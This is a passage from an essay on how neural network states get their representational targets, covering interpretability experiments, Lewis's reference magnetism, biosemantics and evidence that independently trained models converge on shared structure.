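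*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests that researchers also need to look in the right part of activation space. The activations for "boat" carry information about its spelling and its rhyme with "coat" as well as its meaning, and the paper argues that this sort of arithmetic works only within the part that carries meaning. The overall distance between two activations may therefore be a poor guide to the relation a model uses.

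### Counting characters to break a line

Predicting line breaks provides much clearer evidence. Lines in old emails and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model must compute from tokens alone how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one of their prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line.

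The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists mainly through six dimensions, and those for line widths lie along a second curve. Certain attention heads, which compare one token's activations with another's, rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between a count and a width is at most about 0.25, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. Afterwards it is close to 1 when the count is just below the width, so the head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

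These heads respond to the relation between the count and the width, not to either one alone, as causal sensitivity requires. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average activation for other counts, and the model's line-break prediction changed to suit the new count. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activations greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. So the model's success depends on how well the curve matches the number of characters. A curve that tracked the number of tokens would do worse, because two lines with the same number of tokens can differ in length.

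However, characters and line breaks are features of the text itself. The result shows that a language model can meet both conditions, but not that any model meets them for a target outside the text.

### If Poland moved its capital

Text about colours or capitals can fail to match the world, and we then have to decide what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model trained before the move does the same.

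| Task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" while usage lags | "Warsaw" once usage has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people write | Success | Success | Failure |
| Stating the capital correctly | Success | Failure | Failure |

The model's internal states are the same in all three columns. Its success depends on whether those states match how people pair the names of countries and cities if its task is to predict text, but on whether they match where governments have put their capitals if its task is to answer correctly. Use can therefore fix the target only if something first determines which task the model is performing.

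### How training sets the task

For Shea, the task depends on history. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped to establish or preserve the behaviour that produces it. This can happen through natural selection, by helping an individual survive, or through learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past, and they kept this habit because those things were usually flies, which are nutritious. A frog that swallows a flying pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet is small and black.

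Williams applies this account to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error in predicting the next token. If a false sentence is the most likely continuation, pretraining rewards the model for predicting it. In later training from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, often for honesty and helpfulness, so they can reject an answer because it is false. Their preferences train a second network, whose scores guide further changes to the model. Williams concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text, while later feedback can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

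The conclusion about feedback needs some care, because raters reward what they believe. While the news from Kraków is still spreading, many of them would approve of "Warsaw". A defender can reply that raters have mostly approved of correct capitals because those capitals were correct, just as frogs have mostly benefited from snapping because they caught flies. That seems right for capitals, which raters know or can look up. But where raters share a mistake, their feedback reinforces it, so it can't give the model the task of getting that subject right. (The gap between approval and what people really want also matters for a system's goals.)

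### Testing rival targets

Even if a model's overall task is to predict text, some of its intermediate states might represent the world. Williams imagines a model that has to write in the voice of someone with a poor grasp of geography. The model might start from a representation of the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Matching the world would be a step towards predicting the text. Another model might skip that step and rely entirely on which names tend to occur together.

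We need cases where the two structures differ to find out which kind of model we have. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could shift a layer's activations towards the true pattern of capitals, and separately towards the pattern of word use, and see which change improves performance more. For a model with only pretraining, they should measure how well it predicts text, even when they are testing whether it represents the world. For a model whose later training rewarded truth, they should measure whether its answers are correct.

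In a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues used a probe to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the cities' true positions. Pushing them away made the models much worse at saying which country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. This is evidence that the models use those directions. But Williams thinks factual accuracy was the wrong measure of success, because both models had only pretraining. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare geography with a rival structure. Since text statistics contain a good deal of geographic information, pushing a city's activations away from its true position probably also makes them a worse match for how people use the city's name.

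### When any algorithm passes

An intervention test can also be too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. One task uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then state that Kristi gave something to someone. The network should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

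To test for this, researchers run the network on two sentences that differ in the order of the names. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly records the order from one run into the other, then check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. To find that part, they first train an alignment map that converts the activations into new coordinates. They then replace some of the coordinates with those from the other run and convert the result back. A linear map can only pick out directions in activation space, but a more flexible one can rearrange the space in almost any way.

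Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. The proof makes some technical assumptions, of which two are especially important:

- Each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input, so the map has everything it needs to work out what the algorithm would do after a swap.
- Each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, so the map can always supply one that produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

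The test then succeeds because of the map, whatever the network was doing.

Their experiments showed the same problem in networks that can't do the task. In Pythia language models with random weights, a flexible map reached 100% accuracy on the test. The largest model they used, with 410 million parameters, started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible enough map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

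This is a version of Newman's problem in which researchers can freely choose the map rather than the relation. Researchers who use an account based on exploitation risk crediting a network with sensitivity to a relation that exists only in their map.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem. This restriction may not exclude much, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues are less sure. They cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and they recommend linear maps only when there is reason to expect a linear encoding. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that a linear map can also learn some of the task.

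A second safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map did badly. A map that had found the network's own record of the order should have worked for the new names too. The line-breaking study is less exposed to this problem, because Gurnee and colleagues examined the attention heads' weights and substituted average activations rather than training a flexible map to produce the right output.

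### Whether structure does any work

If use determines the target, the structural match may be unnecessary. Shea raised this objection in 2013 against Ruth Millikan, who held that representations must be isomorphic to what they represent and that biological function explains how they can be wrong. In Shea's simplified version of the honeybee's dance, other bees use the number of waggles to judge how far to fly for nectar. The table compares a regular code with a scrambled one.

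| Waggles | Distance in the regular code | Distance in the scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Suppose the watching bees responded to each dance by flying the scrambled distance, and the dancers usually performed it when there was nectar at that distance. The bees would find food just as well, and three waggles would mean 60 m. So the content depends on how the watching bees respond and on why that helped them survive. Once those facts have assigned a distance to each dance, we can always define a relation among the distances that makes the mapping an isomorphism. Shea concluded that function alone, without isomorphism, determines content in Millikan's theory.

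The objection doesn't apply to every representation. The bees respond to one dance at a time, but the person with the map of Oxford compares distances between marks. If we scrambled the marks, someone who measured routes on the map would choose bad ones. Shea accepted that structure can contribute to content in such cases, as long as the user can detect the relation on the map and the matching relation in the world affects the user's success.

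A regular code can cover new cases. If the bees' code sets distance at 300 m divided by the number of waggles, a dance with six waggles would mean 50 m even if no bee had ever performed it, provided that the bees' response follows this rule. The scrambled code assigns no distance to six waggles. Likewise, if the year 1742 is missing from a network's training text, a position on its curve of years can give it a state for 1742 only if later layers use the order of the years.

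### Detectors and maps

Some critics, including Nirshberg and Shapiro, argue that even a simple detector counts as a structural representation. Artiga discusses their argument using crickets, which have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster with ultrasound than without it. The relation "fires 50 times faster than" then matches the relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise, and the cricket escapes because the cell is in the right state at the right time.

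Artiga replies that the cricket uses the cell's two states but not the relation between them. If a substance made the cell fire 100 times faster instead of 50, the cricket would escape just as often, as long as each state still went with the right sound. In general, if a system exploits a relation, weakening the match should harm its performance and strengthening the match should improve it.

This test distinguishes the map of Oxford from the cricket's cell, but it doesn't give maps more determinate targets. Nirshberg and Shapiro hold that the two kinds of representation are equally determinate, and they seem to be right. A frog's detector could be about flies, food or small dark things, and a map could be about any domain with the right structure. In both cases we narrow the choice by asking what explains the system's success. Structure alone therefore doesn't settle the target, but that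 is no objection to using success to choose among the candidates.

### Redescribing success

A permutation can also change how we describe the network's success. Take the network with four states, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, for stations *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Suppose passengers use it to find how many stops apart two stations are, and asking about *A* and *B* activates *p* and *q*. Its answers are good because the order of its states matches the order of the stations.

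This explanation excludes the floors of the office block. If the railway opened a new station between *A* and *B*, some of the network's answers would become wrong, but a new floor in the office block wouldn't make any of them wrong. A fixed list of pairs fails as well, because it can't explain why the network would do worse on a different line.

The reversed assignment, in which *p* stands for *D* and *q* for *C*, fits the present line equally well. If it were correct, the new station would make the network's answer about *r* and *s* wrong, but the station would actually make the answer about *p* and *q* wrong. We can exclude the reversed assignment in this way only because questions about *A* and *B* activate *p* and *q*, so the argument from use depends here on a causal link.

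A relabelled assignment is harder to exclude when its relation follows the line. Here *p* stands for *B*, the stand-in for *A*, and *q* stands for *D*, the stand-in for *B*. We can then describe the network's task as taking two stand-ins and reporting how many stops separate their originals. The network succeeds at this whenever it succeeds at the ordinary task. Any change in its match with the stations changes its match with the stand-ins equally, so no experiment can strengthen the first while weakening the second.

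A defender of exploitation can answer that the passengers want to travel between *A* and *B*, and that the description in terms of stand-ins works only because it copies the ordinary one. Since the two descriptions always agree about when the network succeeds, this answer assumes that the ordinary properties explain success better, which is a claim about their naturalness.

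## Naturalness as a constraint on reference

We could prefer the ordinary description of the railway network's success to the one in terms of stand-ins because pairs of stations that are next to each other have something real in common, whereas the relation among stand-ins is an arbitrary construction. If naturalness also limits what a state can represent, the relabelled assignment is worse even though it fits equally well.

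### Balancing fit against eligibility

Lewis took this idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists in 1980 though he was not one himself. In Merrill's version, a class of things is eligible for a word to refer to if it follows the real divisions in nature, and ineligible if it does not. Lewis preferred degrees of eligibility. He ranked silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. He ranked grue things, in turn, above a random assortment.

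For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's theories true and giving their words eligible (natural) referents. A word can still refer to unnatural things, as "grue" refers to grue things. Lewis left the relative weight of the two criteria vague and accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. His constraint depends on how natural the referents actually are, whatever anyone's theory of naturalness says, so the "just more theory" reply has no more force against it than against a causal constraint.

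Lewis thought that physicists discover the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. The longer it takes to define another property in terms of these, the less natural it is. Cats and puddles would need very long definitions, but a random assortment of things would need an even longer one. People could have a word for cats long before they had words for the properties of quarks, because an interpretation also has to fit what people say. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism, since it implies that natural properties attract words.

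### Why a permuted reading loses

Robert Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, suggests a toy measure that counts the connectives, such as "and" and "or", in the shortest definition of each thing a word stands for, and adds up the counts. We can try this on the railway by pretending that "is next to" and the station names need no further definition.

| Assignment | When *x* and *y* stand in the relation that "neighbours" represents | Connectives |
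|---|---|---|
| Original | *x* is next to *y* | 0 |
| Relabelled, with a fixed list | *x* is *B* and *y* is *D*, or *x* is *D* and *y* is *B*, or one of four more such pairs | 11 |
| Relabelled, following the line | *x* is the stand-in for some *u*, and *y* is the stand-in for some *v*, and *u* is next to *v* | 16 |
| Row reversed | *x* is next to *y* | 0 |

The count of 16 includes a definition of "*x* is the stand-in for *u*": *x* is *B* and *u* is *A*, or *x* is *D* and *u* is *B*, or *x* is *A* and *u* is *C*, or *x* is *C* and *u* is *D*. This definition has seven connectives, and we need it twice. A real definition of "is next to" in terms of particles would be enormous, but the definition for the stand-ins would be even longer because it would contain the whole of that definition and add to it.

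Robert Williams (2005) makes the point generally in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*. If the shortest definition of a property has *n* symbols, the obvious definition of its permuted version has at least *n* + 1, though a shorter one may exist. Permuting individuals can also leave the properties exactly as natural as before. When we reverse the row, for example, the relation is still "is next to", and *D* is as natural a referent as *A*.

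Williams's examples of symmetry are the complex numbers, where we can swap *i* and −*i*, and a universe that repeats itself. He suggests that we could accept some indeterminacy in such unusual cases. But symmetrical targets, such as the days of the week and modular addition, are common in research on networks, and naturalness doesn't help to choose among the alternatives that their symmetries allow.

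Williams defends letting the length of a definition affect what a word means, on the grounds that an interpretation is a theory of a language and simplicity makes any theory better. But a theory's simplicity depends on the vocabulary it is written in. If *F* means "is such that the whole of physics is true", then "Something is *F*" states all of physics in one short sentence. Lewis prevented this by comparing theories only when they are written in terms of natural properties, and the same rule penalises permuted interpretations.

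The proposal also matches how we interpret old theories. Before the twentieth century, physicists' use of "mass" fitted both rest mass and a quantity that includes kinetic energy. According to Williams, we now read Newton as writing about rest mass, the more interesting quantity in physics.

### The arithmetical interpretation

The argument about longer definitions works only against readings that we build from the ordinary one. Williams therefore uses a different construction, due to Leon Henkin, which produces an interpretation for any consistent theory in first-order logic. For example, the theory "Something is a dog, and something is not a dog" is true if the objects are the numbers 0 and 1 and "dog" applies only to 0, although this interpretation has nothing to do with dogs.

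Williams applies this to everything that people find too obvious to question:

1. Suppose that these platitudes are consistent and could all be true in a world containing exactly *n* things. Henkin's construction then makes them true of the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1.
2. We can define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. Suppose that all the lists together contain *m* connectives.
3. Imagine a world like ours down to the quarks, but where quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of smaller ones still, and so on. People there accept the same platitudes, so the lists still contain *m* connectives.
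4. Every extra layer lengthens the definition of "human" in terms of the most basic particles. With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation needs more than *m* connectives and is less eligible than the arithmetical one.

In such a world, people would talk exactly as we do, but the ordinary interpretation of their words would be wrong. Williams adds that our world might be one of these, since nobody knows *m* or how long a definition of "human" would be.

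In *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, Drobňák (2021) replies that Williams has shown only that the arithmetical interpretation fits equally well whatever the particles are like, not that it stays equally natural. An interpretation's naturalness depends on its definition in terms of basic properties, and Drobňák argues that we can compare two interpretations only if we define both in terms of the same ones. Otherwise, comparing a definition that uses 2,000 connectives in mathematical terms with one that uses 2,500 in physical terms is like comparing the number of inches in one high jump with the number of centimetres in another.

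This reply shows that the comparison needs a common unit, but the restriction may exclude too much. People talk about numbers, and unless we can define numbers in terms of particles, the restriction would also rule out the correct interpretation of "7 is prime". A critic could also avoid the restriction by replacing the numbers with *n* basic particles, since Henkin's construction works with any objects. If we could pick out each particle briefly, the lists would use physical terms and need not get longer as we added layers.

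A better reply is to require an interpretation to do more than make platitudes true. On the arithmetical interpretation, "Grass is green" means that a certain number is on a certain list, which would be true whatever colour grass was. The interpretation therefore fails the accuracy test, just as a fixed list of stations does. Williams aims the argument only at theories that require an interpretation to make accepted sentences true, and leaves open whether it also works against theories based on linguistic conventions. For a network, exploitation already rules out a list of numbers, because no fact about the list explains why passengers get good answers.

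Lewis's defenders could also say that some large-scale properties, such as biological ones, are perfectly natural in their own right. Extra layers of particles would then not affect how natural those properties are. But if biology has perfectly natural properties, semantics might have them too, and reference could be one of them. Naturalness would then no longer explain reference in terms of anything more basic.

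Another option is to take "more natural than" as basic instead of defining it by length. Williams points out that we would then have trouble ranking whole interpretations. Suppose that three interpretations differ over "rock", "tree" and "human". The first could be more natural than the second for two of the words, the second more natural than the third for two, and the third more natural than the first for two, so that none is obviously the most natural overall.

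### Natural by whose standard

In *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams 2010), Sensible Sandy measures the length of definitions in terms of natural properties, while Crazy Cate uses permuted counterparts of those properties. By Cate's measure, the permuted readings have the short definitions. Sandy and Cate agree about the truth conditions of every sentence but disagree about what its words refer to.

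Following Hartry Field, Williams suggests that the choice between them might be conventional, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. This assumes that nothing else in our theories depends on what the parts of sentences refer to. Even so, some conventions are better than others, and Cate's seems as perverse as a rule that all drivers switch sides at midday. Cate could answer that it seems perverse only by Sandy's measure. We can reject that answer only if we accept Lewis's view that some classes are objectively better than others.

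We could give up that view and measure definitions in English. We would then not have to define shoes in terms of particles, but Williams raises several problems. If the French word "vert" covers slightly bluer shades than "green", a measure based on English would wrongly favour interpreting "vert" as green. The measure would also do badly for creatures whose surroundings contain nothing that English has words for. For a network, what the states represent would depend partly on the researcher's language. Egan might welcome that result, but it would not explain how the network has a target of its own.

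### Knowing which properties are natural

Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, collects several objections to naturalness. One is that judgements of naturalness depend on perspective. Michela Massimi argues that classical mechanics might treat position as natural while quantum field theory favours other properties, such as spin. Another objection is that until physics is finished, any verdict about naturalness could turn out to be wrong.

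Neither objection is very serious when we compare a property with its permuted version, because whatever the basic properties are, the obvious definition of the permuted version contains the original definition and adds to it. The objections are more serious when we compare two unrelated properties. We then need to know the length of each definition, and nobody has defined even "shoe" in terms of particles.

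It is also puzzling that the basic properties of physics should affect what the ancient Romans referred to, since no Roman knew what those properties were. Williams answers that someone interpreting a language looks for the simplest theory that fits how people use it. If a word refers to whatever the best such theory assigns to it, this is the right way to find out what the word refers to. Williams credits Paul Boghossian with the point that this answer helps the theorist more than the speaker, who doesn't normally learn what words mean by comparing theories. Researchers who study networks are in the theorist's position, so this limitation matters less to them.

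### What Lewis believed

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never accepted reference magnetism as a theory of word meaning. In his paper on Putnam, Lewis was repairing a theory he did not accept, on which all words get their meanings from the total theory that contains them. He warned at the start of that paper that it would be better to begin with people's attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, than with their language.

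In Lewis's own theory of language, conventions connect whole sentences with the situations in which people may utter them. No convention fixes what "London" alone refers to, so a grammar can assign it anything that produces the right results for sentences. Schwarz finds only two uses for naturalness. It settles the truth conditions of sentences too long for anyone to use, and it helps determine mental content. If Mary orders mushroom soup, her behaviour might also fit a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, but we attribute the ordinary desire to her because it is more natural. Schwarz thinks naturalness may be unnecessary even for these purposes, partly because we can assume that other people's basic beliefs and desires resemble ours.

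Williams sees more continuity in Lewis's work. By 1975 Lewis already held that words have the meanings the best grammar assigns them, but he worried that "best" was subjective. On Williams's reading, natural properties later gave Lewis an objective standard of simplicity. Schwarz's historical case is strong because it explains the warnings in Lewis's paper and why his other work on language rarely mentions naturalness. It doesn't show that reference magnetism is false, but someone who wants a natural target for each direction in activation space can't simply cite Lewis, because he assigned content to whole brain states.

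### Whether naturalness can overrule speakers

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, distinguishes versions of magnetism by where naturalness gets its influence:

| Version | Role of naturalness |
|---|---|
| Weak | It matters only when speakers' own theory says that the referent is natural. |
| Strong | It matters whatever speakers think. |
| Ultra-strong | It can also overrule speakers' informed and careful judgements. |

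The ultra-strong version implies that "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is simpler than the continent's real outline. Almost everyone would then be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers rejects this version because the evidence for magnetism comes from speakers' judgements. People who learned the chemistry judged that "gold" refers only to the element, not to fool's gold as well. Speakers expect "gold" and "mass" to stand for something natural, but they don't expect this of "Canberra".

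If naturalness never overrules speakers' judgements about reference, Chalmers sees little reason to give it a role outside them. It could still settle cases that speakers' theories leave open, but then it would only need to fix what the word "natural" refers to, and those theories could fix what other words refer to. Chalmers finds this odd and looks mainly to conscious experience and people's inferences to explain reference. He still allows naturalness a limited role outside these judgements where speakers' dispositions don't settle what a word means. For example, it might explain why "plus" means addition even for someone who makes mistakes with large numbers.

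This argument is convincing for words, but it doesn't carry over easily to networks. The railway network has no views about whether its states stand for something natural, so the weak version doesn't apply to it. Naturalness must either constrain what those states represent independently of the network's views or not constrain it at all, and we can't use the network's judgements to decide which.

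### Beyond names and predicates

Even if naturalness settles what names and predicates stand for, it may not settle what other words mean. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, shows this for the word "something". A language with no word for knowledge presumably can't say that someone knows that grass is green, and English probably has similar gaps, which are properties that no English predicate expresses. We can reinterpret "something" so that it yields "monkeys fly" when combined with one of these properties but works normally with every other property. No English sentence combines "something" with that property, so every sentence keeps its truth conditions, and every predicate keeps its natural meaning.

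Sud's second construction changes the meaning of a predicate as well as the logical words. Sud takes a predicate that could never be true of anything, such as "non-self-identical", and assigns it a perfectly natural property that nothing in our world has. Sud then reinterprets the logical words so that every sentence keeps its truth conditions. Since the new property is perfectly natural, we can't object that it is gerrymandered. Sud concludes that anyone who uses naturalness to answer Putnam should also require natural meanings for logical words.

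Although a network has no word for "something", its later layers combine states, and we have to say what each combination represents. We could assign the right stations to the railway network's states and still misread the step that counts stops, by taking it to compute something other than the number of stops for questions the network can never receive. To rule this out, we would need to prefer interpretations that use natural operations as well as natural relations.

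### Colours, distances and text

Naturalness is therefore a good reason to reject the stand-ins on the railway and the quadrillions of ways to rearrange the distances among 18 colours. It is a much weaker reason to think that a language model's states represent colours rather than the use of colour words.

Colour similarity depends on how human eyes and brains respond to light, so a definition of it in terms of particles would have to describe those eyes and brains. A definition of how often two colour words occur together would have to describe human writing. Both definitions would be immensely long, but neither relation is gerrymandered, and researchers use both relations in explanations. Nobody can say which definition is shorter. Loyola and colleagues found that, for some newer models, the pattern of colour language may fit better than colour perception. Colours would then have to be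 natural enough to make up for their poorer fit, but Lewis didn't say how to weigh naturalness against fit.

Lewis's measure is easier to apply to places, but the result is suspicious. Lewis counted relations in space and time among the basic ones, so distance is much more natural than how often two place names occur together. If both fitted a model's states about equally well, the measure would favour distance regardless of how later layers used the states, and even if training had never rewarded the model for getting a distance right.

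### Biological function as a rival

In Millikan's theory, biosemantics, a state's content depends instead on how earlier states of its kind helped the systems using them to survive. Kawczyński compares how biosemantics and magnetism stop a regress in which every account of reference needs a further account to interpret it. Both do so by appealing to facts outside language. Kawczyński prefers biosemantics because an established science studies evolution, whereas there is no science of naturalness.

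He judges that both theories resolve indeterminacy with ease. That overrates magnetism, which can't choose between the two directions along the railway line. Biosemantics has a similar problem, because a toad's detector, like the frog's, might have the function of detecting food or of detecting the way food usually moves. Kawczyński replies that the facts about evolution are definite even when biologists can't state them, and that small differences in selection eventually break such ties.

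That may work for food and movement, since one can occur without the other, but it can't work for properties that always occur together in the animal's history. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish between such properties, and Kawczyński illustrates the point with having a heart and having kidneys. Relabelling creates the same difficulty here as it did for exploitation, so a defender of biosemantics who wants to exclude stand-ins also needs something like naturalness.

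Critics such as Stephen Stich have objected that biosemantics can't explain states in computers, which natural selection did not produce. Shea's account avoids this objection by also counting learning from feedback, so a network's training can take the place of evolution. To decide whether a model represents colours or colour words, a defender of this approach would ask which match helped the model during training, and the length of a definition doesn't settle that.

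## Agreement among independently trained models

Lewis's measure of naturalness depends on comparing definitions that nobody can write out, but agreement between networks may be another way to find out which structures are natural. If networks with different designs and training data all arrange colours in the same way, the arrangement may belong to colours themselves and not to any one network. Colours would then seem a better candidate for what the networks' states represent.

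### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, better networks recover more of the world that produced this data.

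To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the pair scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all pairs.

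Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the models shared 1.6 neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten and score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

They also offer a mathematical account of what the models might be converging on. It uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

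PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

If snow features in 10% of moments, skis in 5% and both in 4%, they occur together 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 8 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 8. Huh and colleagues show that networks trained to recognise which observations occur together do best when the dot product of two observations' activations equals their PMI plus a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events shared either, pictures would occur together exactly as often as their captions. A network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would therefore end up with the same table of dot products.

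Huh and colleagues admit that real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. But even in the imaginary world, the result depends only on how often events occur together, not on what the events are, so a different series of events with the same probabilities would produce the same table. Huh and colleagues accept that an "event" could be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning.

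*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution isn't a representation. It treats the "world model" as only an arrangement of activations that reproduces pointwise mutual information (PMI). On this reading, the models recover relations and co-occurrence, but nothing in the mathematics connects these with one particular set of things in the world.

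*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform". The permitted transforms must be limited, for example to rotation and scaling. Otherwise, any two networks would count as having converged if each gave a different activation to every input in a shared set, which is Newman's problem again.

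Huh and colleagues also worked out how often colours occur together in small photographs, and got roughly the same colour layout as CIELAB and language models. This is good evidence that the layout doesn't come only from quirks of language. It also adds a candidate for what a state represents, which could be how colours look, how people write about them, or which colours tend to appear together in pictures.

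### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can look more alike purely by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, one of which is width, the number of coordinates in an activation. Suppose two sets of random, unrelated activations for *n* inputs have *d* and *d′* coordinates, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared sample covariances between the coordinates of one set and those of the other add up to *dd′*/(*n* − 1) on average. Unrelated activations therefore score higher on CKA, a standard measure that compares two complete tables of similarities, as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs.

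The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by working out how well the same models would match if the pairing of pictures and captions meant nothing:

1. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%.
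2. Calculate the score for the real pairs, including the search for the best layers.
3. Shuffle the captions so that pictures get the wrong partners, apply the same shuffle at every layer, and repeat the whole calculation, search included. Do this many times, for example 200.
4. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled scores in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold, τ.
5. If the real score *s* is above τ, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

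Suppose a small model scores 0.40 for agreement with the vision model, with a threshold of 0.25, and a large model scores 0.52, with a threshold of 0.40. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, even though the large model's raw score is higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic rise with model size. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for another measure of overall shape, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. The models agreed only on which items are near which, not on distances, even within small neighbourhoods. Comparisons of language models with video models gave a similar result.

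They call the surviving claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but models that agree on neighbours may agree on little else. They report little evidence of wider convergence but do not claim to have ruled it out. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that it is still unclear how to interpret the contrast between strong local and weak global agreement.

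Distances are more useful than neighbours for deciding which of two structures a model represents. Colour vision and the way people talk about colour can both place violet next to purple but differ in how far they place either from olive. To tell which of the two a model's states match better, we would want to compare the larger distances, but the evidence that independently trained models converge is weakest for those distances.

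### Translating between models without examples

Models that all process text agree much more closely. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They built a translator called vec2vec that converts one model's vectors into another's. For each pair of models, they trained it on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages, so no text appeared in both forms.

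The translator sends each vector into a shared space and out again in the other model's format. Training rewards it when:

- another network can't tell the translated vectors from real ones;
- a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own format comes out unchanged;
- a vector translated into the other format and back returns to where it started;
- the similarities between vectors survive translation.

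Jha and colleagues tested this by translating a text's vector and checking whether the nearest real vector in the other model belonged to the same text. The table shows how often it did. A model's backbone is the pretrained network its developers started from.

| Texts | Number of candidates | Different backbones | Same backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based questions and answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% |
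| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% |

Without translation, the success rate on the first row was about 0% for models with different backbones. The success rate for translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

This is strong evidence that these models share a detailed structure. It is also evidence that the structure has few symmetries, for the same reason as in the colour-matching studies.

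Jha and colleagues go further and call the shared space universal. They report that the translations preserve information about "alveolar periostitis", a condition that never appears in the translator's training data. But it may well appear in the embedding models' training data. The poor results for medical records also suggest that the translator learned much of the match from the kind of text it trained on. And all the models except CLIP learned only from text, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the shared structure represents what the texts are about or how people write them.

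### Whether matching could teach a model what words refer to

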